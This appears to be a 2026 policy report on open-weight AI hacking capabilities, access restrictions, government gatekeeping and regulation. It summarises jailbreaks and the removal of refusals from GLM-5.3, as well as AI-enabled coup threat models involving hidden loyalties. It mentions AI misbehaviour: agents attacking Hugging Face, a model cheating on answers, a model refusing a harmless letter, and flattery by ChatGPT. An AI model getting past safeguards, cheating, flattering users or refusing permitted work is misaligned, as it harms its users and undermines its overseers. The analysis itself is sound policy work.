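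Nobody can be sure how long the secret will last. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third may well do the same. A rumour was enough to lead Chainguard to the PHP flaw, and the joint statement likewise confirms there is something to find. But it would have been hard to persuade thousands of organisations to hurry an expensive change without telling them why.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to be continuing. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument for doing the research, but it also means that hiding the results can only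 delay adversaries. The delay could be short if the Financial Times is right about the companies' security, since a state that broke in might find the methods along with the models.

Even a long delay would not protect some data. According to Free Press Journal, the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. A new encryption standard protects only the copies encrypted with it, not those that adversaries already have.

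## How long do restrictions last once open-weight models catch up?

Restrictions on a new hosted model now stay effective against hacking for about four to seven months. By then, somebody has usually released an open-weight model that is about as good at hacking, and anyone who can run it no longer needs the original developer's permission.

This time limit applies to each capability, so a developer can still restrict its next, stronger model. But each restriction lasts only until one developer anywhere releases an open equivalent, and nobody can reverse that release. A new open model doesn't reach quite everyone at once. *GLM-5.3*, one of the strongest, has 753 billion parameters, according to its download page. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of nearly 50 ordinary laptops, so most users rent computers or pay a company to run the model for them.

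### Measuring the lag

To measure the capability lag, testers give open and hosted models the same tasks, find the hosted model whose results are closest to the open one's, and count the months between their release dates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience in security, and also had them attack simulated company networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

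The best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) had released in June. It matched a four-month-old hosted model on the short tasks and one nearly seven months old on the networks. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

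The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was about four months behind the leading hosted models in hacking ability and about six months behind in general ability. CAISI used a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. This allows models given different tests to be compared on one scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task.

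| What the testers measured in GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closest hosted model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking overall (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |

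How far open models lag depends on the task. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open model from January 2026. The model was competitive with hosted models at most two months older on structured security tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Neither government body measured a separate lag for biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities.

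A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Claude Mythos Preview at 57.2%. Vetted users had been using Mythos Preview since April. AISI said it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made that spring.

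By November the gap looked small on some tests. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises a Wired report on tests by the evaluation company Vals, in which models tried to break into two simulated company networks. A version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI gives only to approved users met about 81% of the objectives, and an open model from DeepSeek met 73%. In the harder network, where the attacker had to go through one company to reach another, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. An attacker could therefore make at least five attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger, which would make up for some failures if the failed attempts didn't alert the victim.

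Open models did better than hosted ones in a test by the Israeli company A Security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws that the company had planted in web applications, more than any of the five hosted models. But the hosted models came only from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and OpenAI's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, already had a successor. Neither November result gives a lag in months, and both are compatible with the earlier estimates.

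### The case of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company kept GLM-5.2's base model and improved it entirely through post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. Z.ai wrote that hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws and confirming that they are real, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. GLM-5.3 was much weaker at turning flaws into attacks. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's result but below Mythos 5's 78.0%.

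Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to assess the risks and strengthen the safeguards. It gave selected partners early access and said only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions, through its own "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

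Z.ai presented this as a challenge to Anthropic, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. The company also admitted that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. The trusted-access tier could therefore restrict only customers of Z.ai's own service, and anyone the company turned away could wait two weeks and download the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary guardrails with OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent ones.

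After GLM-5.3 was released, Anthropic tested it and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's researchers also made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that refused less and kept most of its ordinary abilities. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others reached similar conclusions about the model's strength. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems,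 according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

The security company Irregular tested both of Z.ai's models on attacks with many stages that depend on one another. GLM-5.2 often started well but completed none of the attacks, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 and refused nothing, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. So GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with the model that Anthropic restricted in April, but the frontier was by then well ahead of both.

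Irregular also found that when it planted flaws in open-source programs, code GLM-5.3 remembered from its training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model can't rely on such memory when it attacks a company's private software. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in hosted models, so memory may make both kinds of model look better at finding flaws than they are, but it may not distort the lag between them much.

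### Epoch AI's experiment

Epoch AI, an American research group, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap in Firefox, which about 200 million people use. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe giving the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, including Mozilla's fixes for the next version.

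GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its attacks were web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as they loaded. The fastest took 12 hours to build, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. In Anthropic's earlier experiment on Firefox, the restricted Mythos Preview did most of this work on a single component, and the company's best public model could do little of it.

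The low price excludes much of what Epoch spent on the Firefox work, which came to more than $100,000 in total, including building a realistic test environment. Epoch spent a similar sum on Google's Chrome without success. Real attackers would also have to get victims to visit the page. To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, the model needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Epoch reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make the next attack harder. Ament and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

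None of the companies that ran the model for Epoch, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise but otherwise acted as a real attacker would. Companies that host open models could in principle watch for misuse, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but this experiment gives little reason to think the hosts do so effectively.

### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

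The release of GLM-5.3 allows a rough test of predictions made when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said then that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought such warnings were exaggerated, but *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, conceded that the danger to computer systems was more tangible than earlier worries about open models.

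In early autumn, Lambert went further, concluding that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert thought an accidental release would have led to more attacks, but by speeding up what was already happening.

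After the events of Black October, Lambert returned to the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October. He largely stands by it but admits to being nervous. He expects a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software, and no longer thinks "fine" is clearly the right word for that. He also gives more credit to people who predicted a period of instability, such as Mowshowitz, who wrote in April that an open Mythos would bring chaos.

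Wiblin's prediction has held up poorly so far. Criminals have had a model close to Mythos Preview since late August, but as of Lambert's second article, public infrastructure had not collapsed and the trouble was mostly confined to organisations that run large digital products.

Lambert's own claim is much harder to test, because it concerns April. An attacker who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September faced systems in which Project Glasswing's members had already fixed some of the flaws, all of which would still have been open to an attacker who downloaded Mythos in April. The modest effects of GLM-5.3 may therefore be evidence that the restriction worked, which is nearly the opposite of what Lambert concluded from them.

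Criminals also need time to learn how to use a new model. Soon after GLM-5.2 came out in June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. But Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint said much of the malicious software made with AI wasn't very good, and most criminals lacked the skill to use models on a large scale. Ready-made agent systems such as ARTEX now supply some of that skill, though nobody has established how many of October's attacks depended on open weights.

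In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security executive Joshua Saxe had argued instead that a model criminals could run privately might transform many parts of their business at once, even if it was weaker than the one Anthropic was guarding. The cheap, numerous attacks of October look more like what Saxe predicted than like Wiblin's disaster. His argument also implies that much of the harm can occur even if a restriction on the best model holds perfectly.

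Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a reason to tolerate some of that harm. The damage from hacking with open models is visible, so governments can wait and respond as it grows, whereas a hostile superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was ready. Waiting is reasonable for most hacking but not for engineered biological viruses, and GLM-5.3's first months provide no evidence about those.

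### A rising baseline

Much of this argument is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for judging it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst names a specific threat, then assesses how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Most misuse studies at the time skipped some of these steps.

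The method is less useful when the baseline rises every few weeks. In Z.ai's own comparison, GLM-5.2 scores 24.4% on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 (another Chinese open model, from July) scores 32.2%, and GLM-5.3 scores 54.4%. Kimi K3 scored about 8 points higher than what attackers could already download, so its developer, Moonshot, could say the marginal risk was small. A company that released a model equal to GLM-5.3 in November could say it was adding no risk. Yet the scores of models available to attackers rose from 24% to 54% in about ten weeks, and each developer after the first could use another company's model as the baseline.

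A model can also gain a new ability while its average score rises only slightly. In a joint test, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 on average. An attacker may care much more about that one complete success than about an average. But Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best hosted models did so in about 20.

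Defenders can also lower the baseline. If people fix the flaws between April and August, releasing the same weights adds less risk in August, so the release date affects the calculation. Kapoor and Bommasani's method can account for all of this if the analyst measures added risk from a fixed date, such as a year earlier, and adds up the risk from everything developers have released since. Few companies would have a reason to do that, because the total would include their competitors' models.

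### Can developers make open weights safer?

Refusal training has improved in open models, but people who run their own copy can still remove it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests and that public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The model refused none of ten long tasks that involved building attacks but had no obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

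A more durable approach is to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of that subject without hurting their performance on others. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this far better than ones with earlier safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. They were also small, with less than 1% as many parameters as GLM-5.3.

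Experience in 2026 suggests that filtering training text will help less against hacking than against the misuse of pathogens. Specialised knowledge about pathogens comes from a limited set of texts, which a developer can remove without much loss, but hacking draws on the same understanding of programs that a model needs for ordinary coding. GLM-5.3 learned from the same initial text as GLM-5.2 and became far better at hacking through later practice. Filtering the initial text would probably not have prevented this.

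Developers could instead leave out some of the training on security tasks. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on such tasks, so some of its ability was intended. Without that training, a model would probably be less capable at hacking, but it would also be less useful to people repairing software, and a developer who wants to attract them has little reason to leave it out. Filtering therefore looks most promising in biology, where the potential harm is worst and ordinary users would lose least. It works only if every developer of a leading open model does it, because attackers can choose any model that wasn't filtered.

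### What a few months can buy

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2025 essay that stopping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading is the wrong aim. The first company to reach a new capability spends a great deal on it, but better chips and methods then make it cheaper every year. To stop it from spreading, governments would have to control more and more computers and people. Toner proposes using the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. AISI likewise describes the lag as preparation time.

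On this argument, a restriction can succeed even though everyone knows it will end, but it achieves little if nobody prepares. The buffer can also shrink unexpectedly. Axios reports that the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of training GLM-5.2 on the answers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If Graphistry is right, a developer that offers a hosted model widely may be helping its competitors catch up.

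Some evidence suggests that defenders benefited from the time before GLM-5.3. According to a summary in Mediafax, a study found that 13 large American companies with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed about 120% more software flaws than 267 Chinese technology companies that couldn't use it, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. At that rate, the 13 companies would have disclosed about 2,200 extra flaws in the nearly five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

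The true benefit may be much smaller. Anthropic chose the companies, and when the researchers compared them with 26 large companies outside China, the increase fell to about 40%. At the same starting rate of 29 a month, that would mean about 700 extra flaws. The study also counted disclosures, which protect nobody until users install the fixes. But some of the benefit may have spread further, because outside researchers who used to look for flaws in these companies' products moved on to other companies' software.

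Four months is long enough to patch a browser that updates itself every week, but far too short for a lot of older equipment. Suppose a factory updates each machine once a year, with the updates spread evenly over the year, and every patch is ready on the first day. With a lag of ten months, the longest AISI measured in 2025, 83% of the machines would have the patch before attackers had an equivalent open model. That share would fall to 58% with a seven-month lag and 33% with a four-month lag.

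## Who decides whose hands are the right ones?

At the end of 2026, a few American companies and officials decide who may use the most capable AI models, often under rules that outsiders can't read or challenge. Restricting access keeps dangerous capabilities from some malicious actors, at least for a few months. It also gives power to whoever controls access, so critics object that restriction only moves the danger to the gatekeepers.

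That objection contains three claims: companies will use safety to favour their own interests, governments will use safety powers as leverage, and a small group could seize power using AI that nobody else has. The events of June 2026 provide evidence for the first two. The third is a prediction, but a seizure of power would do by far the most harm.

### June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to show the government their most capable models early. The director of the NSA decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other "trusted partners" get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order does not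 authorise compulsory licensing. The legal publication Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without an existing or new law from Congress.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. When its safeguards passed a risky request to an older model, they told the user, unless the request looked like an attempt to train another model on Fable's answers. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that AI researchers accused the company of misleading users and holding back open-source work. Anthropic made the hidden safeguards visible on 11 June.

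The next day, senior government officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Amodei refused the request, and at 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. To comply, it switched both models off for everyone.

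White House officials at first said they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get round the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts thought such a guarantee might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate".

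By then the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of American organisations that officials had vetted. OpenAI had not planned any such limit. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* quotes a report that the administration would approve customers case by case.

### Protection or leverage?

The US government gave national security as its reason for the June order. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes Lutnick's concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" and describes a disagreement over whether adversaries could exploit the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor flaws that were already known.

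Critics suspected another motive. Anthropic had recently fought the Defense Department over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". According to the Stimson Center, this history raised understandable concerns that officials could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies that don't cooperate. In the same month, Trump ordered military and intelligence agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools.

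This timing is consistent with punishment but doesn't prove it. The jailbreak was real, and the government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter to stop it. Officials also restricted OpenAI, which according to RUSI had been seeking its own deals with the national security establishment, so a grudge against Anthropic can't explain all the restrictions.

The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because it holds whatever the officials' motives were. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI plan, said that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". (Ball was about to join OpenAI.) PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, described an "almost vibes-based system" of approvals. A company that doesn't know what standard it must meet has a strong reason to please the officials who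 apply it. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The blog post on GPT-5.6 also raises the worry that a government could use its control of releases to influence what models tell people about politics. Nothing public shows that officials asked for this in June, but outsiders would have trouble finding out about such a request if it were made in a secret process.

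The evidence about companies is also mixed. Anthropic had a real problem with competitors copying its models, and hiding a safeguard makes it harder to evade. But the hidden limits also protected its business. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, thinks the problem went beyond one bad choice. He writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic's leaders "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

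Companies also try to shape the laws that would bind them. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before the House and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Six weeks later, Amodei published an outline that would let the government block unsafe models and place independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The two proposals are hard to reconcile, which suggests that lawmakers should judge a company's legislative proposals by their text, regardless of its reputation for caution.

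### Countries and organisations without access

The June order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers and some people working for American companies. Legion LegalTech sued the US government because its developers in Canada had lost access, and claimed the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

RUSI's main point is that users in allied countries learned Washington could cut off their access to a frontier model overnight. It expects this to strengthen the case for national alternatives, such as a planned British "sovereign" model backed by defence companies including BAE Systems. Countries with less money may turn to open-weight models that nobody can switch off. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Stimson Center likewise expects some countries to choose Chinese AI over American AI.

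Some of these efforts began before the ban. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February. The June ban may have sped up this trend, but it did not start it. Still, a restriction meant to keep a model from America's adversaries could push friendly countries towards models that America does not control and that nobody can monitor for misuse.

RUSI and the Stimson Center draw different conclusions. RUSI accepts that different users may need different levels of access, but asks who sets the levels, "on what published criteria", and what recourse people have if they are denied access. The Stimson Center accepts that temporarily restricting the first Mythos model may have been right, but would put far more money into making computer systems resilient and far less into limiting access. The two positions are compatible in the short run, since even a brief restriction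 needs fair rules.

### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, sets out the most serious version of the objection. Like Amodei, they start from the fact that would-be dictators depend on people who can refuse to help. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and technicians, plotters would no longer need most of them.

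The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* explains why human staff are an important safeguard in the United States. Soldiers and civil servants have a duty to uphold the Constitution and lack many of the president's legal protections, so they have strong reasons to resist illegal orders. A government could build AI systems that always obey. Such systems would not fear prison or damage to their reputations, and they could act together very quickly while concealing what they had done.

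The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that one of them will stop it. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that ruins it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody ruins it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If machines replace all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 90%. Real people don't decide independently, because many wait to see who is winning, so actual coups succeed far more often than the first figure suggests. Replacing people with machines still reduces the number who might refuse.

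Davidson and colleagues describe three ways for this to happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to one person. Somebody inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into models that the army later uses. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Restricting access mainly increases the danger that a small group will have exclusive use of powerful AI. But giving every citizen a capable chatbot would not fully solve even that problem, because citizens could not use it to stop an automated army. It matters more whether courts, legislatures and competing companies have AI about as good as that of people plotting to seize power, and whether they can inspect what those people are building. This supports sharing models among several institutions, which is a much smaller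 step than publishing them.

No known coup has depended on AI, and armies still consist mostly of people. Replacing them with AI would take years, giving legislators time to notice and object. Hidden loyalties are more worrying because there might be nothing to notice. OpenAI took a week to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a company might well not detect a loyalty that a skilled insider had concealed.

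Companies can also act as a check on governments. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department began because the company objected to certain uses of its models, and Trump's June instruction to the agencies makes such objections harder to make. Removing all power from AI companies would raise the question of who would refuse in their place. But this protection depends on who runs the company. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects to relying on a few executives' discretion for the same reason, and argues that a federal review the companies help design would be no better.

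### Law, private control and computing power

Supporters of restriction can reply that these are arguments against bad gatekeepers, and that the remedy is better rules. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, by the academic computer scientists Asawa and Gonzalez, draws an imperfect comparison with medicine. Private companies develop drugs, but approval also involves regulators, advisory bodies and outside researchers. Few people would say that this gives drug companies too much power, or that everyone should be free to sell any drug.

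The reply answers the claims about companies and governments, provided the law really binds the gatekeeper. RUSI notes, for example, that the EU's AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them under powers published in the AI Act, whereas the American order relies on a classified threshold. The reply is less convincing against a seizure of power, since people planning a coup already intend to break the law. Rules help there only if somebody else can detect the plan and stop it.

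Releasing open weights would leave much of the power where it is now. Zuckerberg's hope that wide distribution will balance power assumes that people can put the models to comparable use. If a company has enough computers to run a million copies of an open-weight model at once, and a university can run only a thousand, the company has a thousand times as much AI labour. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, so very few organisations can afford to build one.

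Open weights protect people against a government or company that wants to cut off their access. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that weaker open models avoid the safety problem but leave the leaders' power intact, and that nobody knows how to keep safeguards in place on stronger ones. They want permanently funded public-interest institutions that work at the frontier and can share knowledge without always releasing weights. Konwinski proposes something similar, a research commons with public and philanthropic money, but concedes that it could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. Such institutions would give governments expert advice from people who don't work for the companies, but they would do less to narrow the gap in computing power.

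### Rules for the gatekeepers

The simplest reform is to make governments publish, in advance, their criteria for judging a model too dangerous. Companies could then prepare, and critics could check whether the government treats competitors alike. A government may have to keep some details of a hacking test secret, but it could still publish what kind of ability the test measures and what happens if a model fails. If companies could appeal to a court or independent panel, officials would have to justify a refusal. Appeals would have to be quick, because a frontier model may be out of date within months.

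Independent approval of releases takes the decision away from the developer, but it is difficult to decide who should do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But a government tester needs enough staff to keep up with every release, and is itself one of the gatekeepers that critics fear. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July the administration was considering a regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, with input from industry. That might reduce political leverage, but it would give the companies more influence over the regulator.

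The main current arrangement is voluntary. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on measures such as internal and external audits, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Several stronger proposals were before Congress as of early December, but none had become law. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

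The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the act would create a senior Commerce Department official for AI security, who would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a close reading of the bill, adds that Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the assessors were still independent of the companies.

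The original FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from adding certain obligations. A revision that Trahan outlined in November would keep stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). States could then still check the power of a company or president who captured the federal regulator.

The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, due process and a "targeted" emergency power to stop dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would require approval before the release of an advanced model, according to Transformer.

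Two other bills focus on security. The American AI Security Act would have the NSA review covered models for up to 60 days, and release would generally depend on following its recommendations. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. This would prevent officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it excludes incidents during structured tests, so the attack on Hugging Face apparently would not have counted.

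Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act goes furthest in limiting economic power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their charters, and every charter would come up for renewal after ten years.

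The sponsors don't all describe their bills as limits on gatekeepers, so the assessments below are inferences from what each proposal would require.

| Proposal | Companies favouring themselves | Governments using leverage | A small group seizing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria and appeal | Helps if companies' own restrictions must meet them too | Helps most, because officials must give reasons | Little effect |
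| FRONTIER Act | Helps while assessors stay independent | Sets a legal threshold, but a political appointee applies it | Helps somewhat, since outsiders would examine developers' internal controls |
| SAFE AI Act | Helps, through outside checks and penalties | Helps if the final text keeps its promise of due process | Helps somewhat, for the same reason as the FRONTIER Act |
| MONITOR Act | Helps, since a company could not approve its own release | Adds a veto that officials could abuse | Little effect on models used only inside a company |
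| American AI Security Act | Helps with security risks only | Gives an intelligence agency great influence, limited by a deadline | Could add to the danger by giving the state early access |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Little effect | Adds an emergency power that officials could abuse | Little effect unless somebody reports an incident |
| National AI Charter Act | Helps most, by separating models from computing power | Adds to the danger, because a company's existence depends on political approval | Helps somewhat, by dividing control of models and computers |

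Most of these proposals regulate companies, so they would not stop a government from building AI that obeys one leader. Davidson and colleagues propose that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. They also want developers to check their models for hidden loyalties. The title of the Institute for Law & AI's paper comes from the Constitution's phrase for the Senate's power to approve appointments, which suggests that the executive should also need the legislature's consent before putting AI in charge of major government work.

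## Can consumers' choices and judgment keep AI safe?

Consumers can punish an AI company whose product serves them badly, but their choices do little for the victims of other people's misuse. Most people are also poor at recognising a cloned voice or a fake photograph, and teaching them to be suspicious can make them doubt real voices and photographs. The question matters for policy because most of the bills before Congress would be unnecessary if consumers could keep AI safe by themselves.

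### The argument from trust

In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg argued that people will adopt AI agents only if they trust them with sensitive details and tasks, and that they won't trust an agent that puts a company's values ahead of their own. He gave the example of a leading model that refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

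In a post on X on 15 September, Zuckerberg (2026) used the same idea to argue against calls to slow AI development until alignment research catches up. He wrote that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so any laboratory that neglects alignment "will fall behind". He added that laboratories face significant liability if their models cause harm.

The argument works well when a fault hurts the buyer and the buyer can see it. An agent that books the wrong flight or deletes a folder will lose customers quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because users complained that it flattered them absurdly. Anthropic likewise made its hidden limits on Fable 5 visible soon after researchers objected.

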